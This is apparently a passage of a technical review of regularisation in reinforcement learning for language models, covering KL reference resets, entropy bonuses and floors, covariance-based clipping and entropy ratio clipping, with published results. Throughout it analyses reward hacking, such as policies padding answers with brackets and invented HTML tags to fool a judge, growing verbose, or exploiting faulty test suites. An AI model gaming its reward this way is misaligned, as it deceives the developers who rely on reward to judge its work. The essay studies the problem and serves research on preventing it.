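Resets let developers use a much stronger penalty than they could with a fixed reference, and some theory explains why this helps. With a fixed reference, the policy can come within ε of the highest possible reward only if β is about the size of ε or smaller. In the previous section's example, a penalty that weak doesn't keep the best responses from becoming rare. With resets, β can stay on the scale of the reward, and running more phases brings the policy within ε. Huang and colleagues prove that β·ln(2C)/ε phases are enough if each is accurate. With β = 1, C = 6 and ε = 0.01, that is about 250 phases.

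Under the same conditions, for most prompts, every policy during training produces a best-scoring response at least half as often as the initial model did. Resets can also greatly reduce the number of gradient steps needed. On an example built to be hard for a fixed reference, that number grows no faster than about 1/ε³ with resets, but exponentially in 1/√ε without them.

The theorem doesn't rule out reward hacking, because "best-scoring" refers to the reward used in training. If a faulty test suite gives an exploit full marks, the exploit is one of the best responses. Under the theorem, training then preserves the model's ability to earn full marks, whether by solving the task or by exploiting the tests.

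The analysis also distinguishes the penalty's role from that of clipping. In its version of PPO, the penalty determines each phase's target policy. Clipping limits the noise from responses whose probability ratios have become very large, and doesn't by itself make the optimisation easier. For rewards between −1 and 1, the clip limits on a whole response's ratio are e^(−2/β) and e^(2/β), so a stronger penalty goes with tighter clipping. At β = 1 the limits are 0.14 and 7.4. At DeepSeek's β of 0.001 they would be e^(−2000) and e^(2000), which is effectively no clipping.

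### Resets against a learned reward model

The hack example predicts that resets should make over-optimisation worse. On a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues found the reverse.

They trained small Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models to summarise Reddit posts. So that they could measure the true reward, they let a larger reward model, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter one, stand in for human judgement as the "gold" standard. It labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries, from which they trained the reward model used in reinforcement learning. They then compared a fixed reference with one that they reset every 200 steps, and tuned β separately for each. The trainer made one update per batch, so clipping played no part. The gold model judged how often each policy's summaries beat human-written ones:

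| Training method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Three of the four models did much better with resets, and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia outperformed the larger Pythia trained without them. Part of the gain may come from longer training, since the paper says resets need many more gradient steps.

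A weaker penalty doesn't explain the result. For Pythia 1B, none of the fixed coefficients tested, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched the resets at any distance from the initial model. Another test kept the initial model as the reference but used a coefficient of β/i in phase i, which gives every phase the same optimum as resets would. This schedule did notably better than a constant coefficient but worse than the resets.

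The most informative comparison is between a fixed reference with β = 0.06 and resets with β = 0.3, which should have the same optimum after five phases by the β/k formula. After 1,200 steps (six phases), the two runs had similar scores from the training reward model, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Ackermann and colleagues remark that the formula doesn't cover the true reward. I would go further, because the formula implies that the two policies are identical, and identical policies must have the same true reward. The gap means that at least one run ended up away from its theoretical optimum, and that the result depends on how the policy gets there during training.

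Their explanation concerns the shape of the reward around the policy. An optimum is sharp if small changes to the model's parameters cause a large loss of reward, and flat if they don't. A policy at a sharp optimum probably depends on a narrow quirk of the reward model. Suppose two responses are so similar that their true rewards can differ by at most m, but the reward model scores them more than K apart, with K larger than m. The reward model's error in predicting preferences, measured as excess loss, is then at least

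2·(σ(K) − σ(m))²·P

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference, and P is how often the policy produces such pairs. With K = 2, m = 0.5 and one pair in ten affected, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

Measurements during training fit this account. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error on the policy's own summaries all shrank. The next phase therefore started from a policy that the reward model could score more accurately. In tests with up to 400 steps per reset, longer phases also gave a better trade-off between gold reward and divergence, although 400 steps took too much compute for regular use. ProRL resets when the reward stagnates, whereas here the useful part of a phase came after stagnation.

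The evidence linking flatness to accuracy is still mostly correlational. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas text is discrete, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that an optimum can be flat and wrong. If flatness is what helps, penalising the size of the gradient should work at least as well as resets, but a direct test gave mixed results. In an ablation with Pythia 1B on the summarisation task, the best run with a gradient penalty reached 58.4%, below even the fixed reference, though these were single runs. Ackermann and colleagues also suggest a simpler reason why resets beat the β/i schedule, one that doesn't depend on flatness. After a reset, the KL penalty holds the policy near the good region found in the previous phase.

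This is consistent with the hack example, where only the exploit earned reward, so every successful optimiser had to find it. A reward model for summaries gives partial credit for many genuine improvements, and a strong penalty makes the policy make them gradually. The experiment shows that resets can delay over-optimisation in that situation, but it doesn't test a reward that only an exploit can earn.

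### Weaker results on other tasks

The advantage largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano both to supply the preferences and to judge the results, and stopped each run early according to its win rate in training:

| Regularisation | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
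| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty, no KL | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

These runs lasted at most 500 steps for the smallest and largest models and 1,000 for the middle one. If the reference was again reset every 200 steps, there was time for only two to four resets, which may be why the two KL methods gave such similar results.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team repeated the whole pipeline, including reward model training, three times. Resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, an average of 30.6%, and the fixed reference scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, an average of 30.4%. Resets scored higher only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, which left the policy the least error to exploit. This counts somewhat against the idea that resets protect against a bad reward model, although three repetitions are too few to settle the question.

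Resets have also had mixed results in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or new samples. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced TR-DPO, a version with resets, in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They were worried that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which shifts probability to text outside the training data. The curvature of the loss also disappears late in training, which makes this shift hard to reverse, and a reset restores the curvature. They acknowledge that resets relax the constraint on distance from the starting model, but argue that moving away is not bad in itself if quality improves.

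With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, resets raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, however, TR-DPO stayed within 2 points of DPO. They guess that, without a reward model, there are no sharp peaks for resets to avoid. The original TR-DPO paper also found only small gains on summarisation at a similar scale, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. In the original paper's test with Pythia 2.8B and resets every 512 steps, the judge preferred TR-DPO in 47.4% of comparisons and DPO in 42.0%.

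The reset interval mattered more than the choice of method. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that with resets every 64 steps, TR-DPO won only 30.4% of comparisons and lost 59.6%. This result and the benefit of longer phases in GRPO suggest that frequent resets remove much of the penalty's value.

### A pull towards a recent policy

After a reference reset, the KL penalty measures distance from a recent snapshot of the policy instead of the initial model, so it limits drift within each phase but not over the whole run. The penalty still covers the full distribution and, unlike ratio clipping, still pulls the policy back. But it pulls toward the latest snapshot, regardless of what that snapshot has learned.

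In the hack example, the reference for the third phase already uses the exploit in 69% of responses. Suppose the developers then repair the tests, so that neither the exploit nor anything else the model can produce earns any reward. A penalty towards the initial model would bring the exploit back down to 0.01%, but the reset penalty would hold it at 69%. Developers could reduce this risk by checking each snapshot for hacking before making it the reference, and going back to an earlier snapshot if it fails.

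*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch et al., 2023) resets the policy instead of the reference. The method keeps a moving average of the policy's parameters. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average, then restarts the average from the initial model. The more slowly the average changes, the closer each reset brings the policy to the initial model. If the average keeps 99% of its value at each step and the interval is 200 steps, the initial model's weight in the average at each reset is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

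Elastic Reset reached higher reward with less drift than the baselines in tests on translation, film-review sentiment and technical question answering, which used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for the last task. Each reset undoes some useful learning along with the drift, but the policy recovered quickly. It could presumably relearn an exploit that consistently earns reward just as quickly, so resetting towards the initial model limits how much reward hacking can build up between resets but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

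## Entropy bonuses and entropy targets

The simplest form of entropy control adds an entropy bonus, α times the policy's entropy, to the objective. The bonus favours policies that spread their probability over more tokens. It is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every token equal probability, whereas a reset KL penalty uses an earlier version of the policy as its reference.

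### A KL penalty towards random text

Writing out the KL divergence of a next-token distribution π from the uniform distribution over a vocabulary of |V| tokens gives

H(π) = ln|V| − KL(π‖uniform)

KL(π‖uniform) equals ln|V| − H, and ln|V| is constant, so adding αH to the objective has the same effect as subtracting α KL(π‖uniform). With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, ln|V| is about 11.9 nats, so a policy with an entropy of 0.3 nats at a given position has a KL divergence of about 11.6 nats from the uniform distribution there.

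With a bonus and no KL penalty, the optimal-policy formula from the first section becomes

π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/α)

This optimum doesn't depend on the initial model, so all responses with the same reward are equally likely, whether or not anyone could read them. If the reward depends only on the final answer, any text before a correct answer earns the same reward. Random strings vastly outnumber explanations, so the optimal policy would then write random tokens followed by the right answer. Real training stops far short of this, partly because a language model usually needs its reasoning to find the answer. But the reward doesn't counteract the entropy bonus when two ways of writing something score the same.

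Using a bonus and a KL penalty together brings the initial model back in a weakened form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α+β))

If α equals β, this takes the square root of every initial probability. An exploit that starts a thousand times rarer than an equally rewarded honest solution ends up only about 32 times rarer. With the KL penalty alone, it would stay a thousand times rarer.

### Equal entropy, different policies

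Two policies can have the same entropy and behave very differently. The distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) over two tokens both have an entropy of 0.33 nats, but the KL divergence between them is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats. If the probability of an exploit rises from 0.01% to 99.99% and that of the honest alternative does the reverse, the entropy is 0.001 nats before and after, while the divergence is 9.2 nats.

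Between those two endpoints, entropy rises to 0.69 nats and then falls. The growth of a rare exploit can therefore look like healthy exploration at first. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a more general result for an idealised training path: entropy initially rises if and only if the better-rewarded strategies tend to start out rarer.

The paper also gives a constructed case in which token entropy, which reflects variety in wording, rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while the entropy over strategies, meaning general approaches to a problem, falls from 2.77 to 2.14. That fall is equivalent to going from 16 equally likely strategies to about 8.5.

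Because the entropy target is an average over tokens, a policy can easily meet it by varying only its phrasing, while using an exploit every time. An average of 0.2 nats per token adds up to 200 nats over a 1,000-token response, and an even choice between an honest solution and an exploit contributes only 0.69 nats.

### Fixed bonuses

Developers have found it hard to choose a fixed α. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tried four values. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than their other baselines.

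*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the Skywork-OR1 reasoning models, which started from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. In a preliminary experiment, an entropy bonus of 0.005 prevented entropy collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test scores. But none of the five values tested on a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model worked. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, while at 0.0001 entropy fell towards zero.

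The right coefficient also depends on the training data. With α = 0.001 and all other settings equal, He and colleagues saw entropy fall steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rise steadily on another. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes the same problem in a 3-billion-parameter model. With the same coefficient, entropy fell when the data contained only mathematics and exploded when the data also included code.

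Response length may explain why such small coefficients can be too large. The Skywork objective applies the bonus at every token, so the total bonus for a response is α times its total entropy. For a response of 10,000 tokens and α = 0.001, raising entropy by 0.1 nats per token adds as much to the objective as a reward of 1, before the advantages are normalised.

The bonus also reinforces its own effect. It pushes a token's output score up by α·π(token)·s, where s is −ln π(token) minus the entropy, as in the section on clip limits. At an entropy of 0.3 nats, a token with probability 0.01 gets about 3,000 times the push of a token with probability one in a million. Very rare tokens therefore get hardly any push until something else makes them more likely, and then the push grows with their probability. That would fit the sudden rises in the Skywork runs.

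Mistral's developers abandoned the bonus and instead adjusted the upper clip limit by hand during training, between 1.26 and 1.28, to keep entropy stable. In a Skywork test with four updates per round, upper limits of 1.25 and 1.265 prevented collapse and improved test scores, but DAPO's limit of 1.28 made entropy rise sharply without improving scores. *Magistral* also reports that telling the model in the prompt to be "as casual and as long as you want" raised its entropy.

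These teams also tried the ordinary KL penalty to control entropy. Cui and colleagues found that it kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. He and colleagues trained a first stage with β = 0.001 and then continued with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the divergence from the reference fell rapidly towards zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving. The effect is stronger than the small coefficient suggests, though a divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, which reduces the reward by 0.1 at this β. *Magistral*, by contrast, reports that the policy diverged substantially even with a penalty, and that keeping a reference model was not worth the memory and compute.

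### Entropy floors

He and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with one that responds to the policy's entropy. Their rule has a target of 0.2 nats and a step of 0.005:

1. Start with a coefficient c of zero.
2. After each training step, add 0.005 to c if entropy is below the target and subtract 0.005 if it is above.
3. Apply the bonus, with α = c, only while entropy is at or below the target.

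A single step below the target sets c to 0.005, ten times the smallest fixed value that led to collapse. What makes this tolerable is presumably that the bonus switches off as soon as entropy recovers. (Read literally, the rule would also make c negative during a long spell above the target. The report says the coefficient is never negative, so the code probably stops at zero.)

Entropy mostly stayed above the floor through all stages of training Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily. In a run with four updates per sampling round, the method prevented entropy collapse and improved test scores, but entropy remained unstable. He et al. suspect that the bonus raised the probability of many unintended tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary, and they advise against the method when a round has many updates.

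Skywork-OR1's experiments suggest that entropy control is often unnecessary. With one update per round, entropy declined only gradually, and a 7-billion-parameter run with no entropy control or KL penalty reached 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025 after 2,700 steps, compared with 70.2% and 54.6% for the released Skywork-OR1-7B. With two or four updates per round, entropy fell to very small values within a few steps and test scores stalled. Runs with equally small batches but one update per round did not collapse, so batch size was not the cause.

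Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used the same rule but set the floor to the initial model's entropy. They measured this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to 1,000 training prompts and got 0.3657 nats. During GRPO training, entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around this value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% without a floor.

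This floor depends on the initial model only through that model's entropy. The bonus that enforces it still pushes the policy towards the uniform distribution, so the policy can return to its initial entropy without moving closer to the initial model's distribution.

### Entropy and the ceiling on accuracy

The main argument for controlling entropy comes from the runs in which nobody did. Cui and colleagues trained 11 pretrained models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Over 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. In every experiment, this curve described the relation closely:

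R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is the average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the model and data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted final accuracy about 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

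The equation's good fit doesn't show that entropy causes the change in accuracy. In these runs entropy fell while accuracy rose, and many smooth curves could connect two such trends. If the relation were causal, lowering entropy would raise R. Cui and colleagues say that the relation may not be universal, and Jin's run with a floor is a counterexample, because accuracy rose while entropy stayed near its starting value. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* derives a relation of the same form, in which ln(b − R) rises linearly with entropy. However, it uses the entropy of strategies, and its slope depends on the starting distribution, whereas the slope in Cui's equation is exactly 1.

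A better reason to expect a ceiling is that a nearly certain policy has little to learn from. If one token has a probability of 0.999, the trainer almost never samples an alternative, and sampling the usual token hardly changes the policy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* cites a formal version of this argument, in which entropy limits the size of the policy gradient.

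### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues propose two methods that act on a few tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages, because the first term of the entropy formula in the section on clip limits equals −Cov(ln π, A). The contribution of one sampled token to this covariance is

c = (ln π(token) − mean of ln π) · (A − mean of A)

with both means taken over the batch. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, c averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. A tiny share of tokens therefore has a very large effect on entropy.

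Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with c between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and removes their gradient. It uses no reference policy, though the published code keeps ordinary ratio clipping, which depends on the old policy.

KL-Cov adds a penalty on KL(π_old‖π), with a coefficient of 1, to the tokens with the highest c (0.2% of the batch for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one). This penalty has little in common with the KL penalty that recipes have dropped, because its reference is the old policy. It therefore returns to zero at the start of each sampling round and has no effect on the round's first update.

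Cui and colleagues describe the risky tokens mainly as likely ones with high advantages, but such tokens can't have a very large c. A log-probability is never above zero, so at an average entropy of 0.37 nats, roughly where Jin's model started, a token's log-probability can exceed the mean by at most 0.37. The highest normalised advantage in a group of eight responses is about 2.6, so the product of the two is below 1 and Clip-Cov would never select such a token.

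At that entropy, c can exceed 1 only for a rare token in a response that scored worse than average. Measurements in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) are consistent with this. After GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 92% of the positive covariance in failed responses and 10% in successful ones. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov seem to work mostly by reducing how much training lowers the probability of rare tokens in failed responses.

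Neither method restrains a rare token that earns reward, such as the first token of a newly discovered exploit. Its log-probability is below average and its advantage is above average, so c is negative.

Cui and colleagues compared the methods on seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight updates per sampling round:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
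| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When the baseline's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's entropy was still more than ten times as high. The larger model's gains may partly reflect a weak baseline. The larger model's GRPO baseline scored 21.8% on AIME 2024, barely above the 7-billion-parameter model's 21.2%, while the DAPO team got 30% from GRPO on the same pretrained model with a different setup.

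### Entropy ratio clipping

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, limit how much entropy can change within a sampling round. At each position they compute

ρ = H(π) / H(π_old)

over the whole vocabulary, and remove the token's gradient if ρ is below 0.95 or above 1.05. The method, ERC, works alongside ordinary clipping and responds to some changes in tokens that the trainer did not sample. In their example, the old policy gives four tokens probabilities of 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0, and the new one gives them 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. The first token's ratio is 0.96, so ratio clipping allows the change, but entropy has risen from 0.42 to 0.67 nats and ERC blocks further updates there.

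ERC does not detect changes that rearrange probabilities without altering entropy. In the example from the section on ratio clipping, an update swapped the probabilities of two unsampled tokens, 0.4999 and 0.0001, which produced a KL divergence of 4.3 nats but left the entropy ratio at exactly 1. ERC also ignores the direction of an update, so it blocks corrections that would bring entropy back into range.

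The limit is very tight, however, where the policy is nearly certain. If a token's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.9989 and one alternative gains the difference, entropy rises by 9%. This helps explain why ERC removed the gradient of 20% of tokens, compared with 0.02% for ordinary clipping, and why most of those tokens were at low-entropy positions.

ERC can therefore delay some exploits more than ratio clipping does. If a position has two options and the exploit's first token starts at a probability of 0.0001, raising it to 0.5 increases entropy from 0.001 to 0.69 nats. This takes 134 rounds if entropy rises 5% per round, compared with 47 rounds under an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio. As with the earlier counts, updates on other tokens can carry a blocked token past the limit, so 134 rounds is not a guaranteed minimum. ERC also doesn't keep entropy near any fixed level, because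 at 5% per round entropy can double in 15 rounds.

Su and colleagues added ERC to DAPO and trained distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. Adding ERC raised AIME 2025 scores from 30.3% to 31.8% for the smaller model and from 45.9% to 48.4% for the larger. The larger model's AIME 2024 score hardly changed, at 62.1% with ERC and 62.0% without it. ERC also beat a KL penalty towards the old policy on the larger model and an ordinary entropy bonus on the smaller one. Su and colleagues didn't test ERC on agent tasks or with programming data.

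### Rankings that do not follow entropy

Independent comparisons give less support for entropy control than the papers that introduced the methods. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method, making four updates per round, and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy per attempt | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
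|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-higher | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Entropy floor at 0.2 | 0.20 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| Entropy floor at 0.3657 | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% |

Final entropy varied by a factor of 30, while average accuracy varied by just over two points. However, every form of entropy control raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

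The relation was different outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, higher entropy went with lower accuracy (rank correlation −0.89). Plain GRPO averaged 12.4%, while the run with the higher entropy floor averaged 6.3%. These models were trained only on mathematics, so the floor may have kept their code unnecessarily random, and a single wrong token can break a program.

Entropy seems to matter for calibration. GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. Jin and colleagues found that a positive entropy bonus reduced this overconfidence and a negative one made it worse.

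Another method controls entropy without a bonus, by giving tokens with positive advantages less weight whenever entropy falls below 0.2 nats. It had the best average accuracy of the entropy-control methods tested, 45.7%, and doesn't push the model towards random tokens. Its gain over GRPO is still less than one percentage point.

Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using one pass over 8,000 problems for each run. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy at 3 billion parameters and KL-Cov at 7 billion, but KL-Cov was slightly worse than GRPO on the smaller model. Under GTPO, a GRPO variant, entropy fell close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the two models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH-500 problems. The ranking of the final models did not follow entropy at either model size. The exact order means little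 because each run used one seed and some benchmarks had only 30 or 40 problems, but a strong general relation between entropy and accuracy should still have been visible.

One Clip-Cov run collapsed. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 60.8% of MATH-500 problems at step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000, and it never recovered. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The paper's results table lists 72.8% rather than 60.8% for the step-3,600 model, presumably from a different evaluation.

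Yu and colleagues suggest that the failure sustained itself. When every response fails, the reward supplies no gradient for Clip-Cov to correct. Clip-Cov only removes gradients, so it couldn't restore lost behaviour anyway. A KL penalty towards the initial model would still supply a gradient, so it might have helped.

Clip-Cov has also worked in a search agent. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of the agent. Entropy collapsed or exploded in earlier versions, but in the fifth, which used Clip-Cov, it settled into a damped oscillation.

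### What is worth preserving

The best argument for entropy control is that it keeps alternatives likely enough for later training to reinforce them. If a useful approach has a probability of 5%, a group of 16 responses includes it at least once 56% of the time. At 0.1%, that falls to 1.6%. This also matters for safety because, after developers repair a faulty test suite, a policy that still solves the task honestly in 5% of attempts can relearn the honest solution quickly, while one that no longer produces it may get no reward to learn from.

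Yu and colleagues tried to measure these alternatives directly. They grouped correct solutions by strategy and found that the trained models kept between 84% and 99.9% of the initial model's variety. Models that kept more also tended to solve more MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 1.00 for the two model sizes. These correlations come from only six and five models, so they are suggestive at best. GTPO, whose entropy was near zero, kept the least variety at both sizes and solved the fewest problems within 64 attempts, although its accuracy on single attempts was respectable.

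Much of a policy's entropy is not useful in this way. Yu and colleagues found that failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 models with usable results. The difference remained in every model when they compared responses to the same questions, and was statistically clear in 10. Keeping average entropy high may therefore preserve the uncertainty that accompanies wrong answers as well as alternative right answers.

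### A fixed anchor in the wrong place

The four questions separate the bonus and the floor from the other methods:

| Mechanism | Distance measured from | What it covers | How long it holds | Pull back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | uniform distribution | whole vocabulary at each sampled position | whole run | towards uniform |
| Entropy floor | uniform distribution | average entropy over the batch | whole run | towards uniform, only below the floor |
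| Clip-Cov | no policy | up to 0.02% of sampled tokens | one update | none |
| KL-Cov | old policy | 0.02% to 0.2% of sampled tokens | one sampling round | towards the old policy |
| Entropy ratio clipping | old policy, by entropy only | entropy at each sampled position | one sampling round | none |

Like the original KL penalty, a fixed entropy bonus covers the full next-token distribution, has a reference that never changes, and pulls the policy towards that reference at every update. But the reference is the uniform policy, which assigns no more probability to honest solutions than to exploits of the same length, or to sentences than to noise.

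In the previous section's example, an exploit had reached 69% of responses when the developers repaired the tests. An entropy bonus would reduce that share, but it would do so by spreading probability over every possible string of tokens. An entropy floor would have no effect if the policy's wording already varied enough to meet it, so the exploit could stay at 69%.

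## Reward hacking with and without these mechanisms

The calculations so far show what each limit permits, which can differ greatly from what happens in training. To measure reward hacking directly, researchers train a policy on an imperfect reward and track a more accurate measure that they don't use in training. Few of these experiments isolate one mechanism, so interpreting each result requires knowing what else was in use.

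### An LLM judge and a rule-based check

Ackermann and colleagues, whose reset experiments used learned reward models, also trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They compared two ways of rewarding correctness. One was a rule that checked the final answer against the stored one, and the other was a judge model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B-Instruct, that scored correctness from 1 to 5 given the problem, the correct answer and the response. In both cases, correctness was worth up to 2 points and following the required format up to 3 more.

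Clipping was again idle, because the trainer made one update per batch. The runs without regularisation therefore had no limit on drift except the size of the optimiser's steps. The others used either a KL penalty towards the initial model, with β = 0.05, or the gradient penalty from the section on resets. The table gives true accuracy on test problems:

| Regularisation | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
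|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When trained on the judge's scores without regularisation, the larger model lost nearly all its initial accuracy. Unregularised policies learned to fill their responses with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores even though the judge had the correct answer in its prompt. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage in the larger model.

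With the rule-based reward, the same penalty had no benefit: it left the larger model's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered the smaller model's by 8 points. A wrong final answer can't earn the 2 points for correctness, whatever text surrounds it, so there was little hacking to prevent. Formatting was the only part of the reward available without solving the problem, and training the smaller model without regularisation did improve its formatting at the expense of some accuracy. This supports DAPO's decision to drop the penalty when answers are integers, but also shows how much that decision depends on the reward.

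The results for the smaller model are averages over three seeds, but those for the larger one appear to be single runs. A gap of 54 points is unlikely to be noise, but one pair of runs can't show how reliable the protection is. In the smaller model, the penalty's gain under the judge was 3.5 points, about the size of the variation between seeds. Ackermann and colleagues reused β from their earlier experiments without tuning it.

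It is a little surprising that β = 0.05 helped at all. The total reward has a range of 5, so the (reward range)/β limit is 100 nats. At the optimum, a 2-point gain from the judge would multiply an exploit's odds by e⁴⁰, enough to make almost any exploit likely. The penalty probably helped by preventing ordinary answers from becoming too rare, since GRPO's form of it mainly resists the loss of old behaviour. It may also have only delayed the hacking until after the run ended.

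The gradient grew as hacking began, so developers could use it to watch for hacking without knowing the true reward, although this would miss a policy that settles on a flat but wrong optimum. A better judge also worked as a substitute for regularisation. An unregularised run with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached about the same accuracy as a run with the gradient penalty and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, in similar training time.

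Ackermann and colleagues describe another result, on the MATH benchmark with a rule-based reward, as a form of reward hacking. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. The evidence for that description seems weak. Accuracy also fell in the three groups in between, nothing suggests that the rule rewarded wrong answers, and ordinary overfitting or instability would produce the same pattern.

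### Clipping compared with a total-variation penalty

Clipping was active in the experiments of Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. Their method, CFPO, replaces the clipped objective for each token with

r·A − |A|·(r − 1)²/(2ε)

where r is the probability ratio and A the advantage. The second term comes from a bound on total variation between the old and new policies. For a positive advantage, the gradient falls to zero at r = 1 + ε and reverses beyond it, so a token that overshoots the limit comes back to it, unlike with ordinary clipping. Both methods measure distance from the old policy.

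The comparison used Llama-3-8B and a learned reward model, and each sampling round supplied several updates, so ratios could move away from 1. Çağatan and colleagues ran each method with a KL coefficient of 0.0001 and with none:

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | Same, length-controlled | Instruction following (IFEval) | Average of six capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.5% | 5.2% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
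| Clipping, β = 0.0001 | 18.2% | 7.3% | 47.0% | 53.1% |
| Clipping, no KL penalty | 16.4% | 8.2% | 44.1% | 50.5% |
| CFPO, β = 0.0001 | 17.1% | 11.3% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 16.1% | 11.6% | 54.2% | 57.2% |

With clipping, responses grew longer as the reward rose, and most of the improvement in win rate disappeared after AlpacaEval's correction for length. Çağatan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking through verbosity. Under CFPO, response length stayed stable, and the model kept more of its earlier abilities.

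A limit that only measures distance from the old policy can therefore reduce hacking over a run of a given length, and the form of that limit matters. How long the benefit would last is less clear. Reward under clipping rose quickly and then levelled off, while reward under CFPO was still climbing steadily at the end, so the two methods may have had different amounts of optimisation despite running for the same number of steps. Their similar raw win rates are evidence that CFPO was not simply undertrained, but its reference moves every round, and nothing in the method would stop verbosity from growing later.

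The KL penalty made much less difference than the choice between clipping and CFPO. With clipping, it raised instruction following by about 3 points but slightly lowered the length-controlled win rate. Because β was so small, the experiment can't show how a strong penalty would have affected verbosity.

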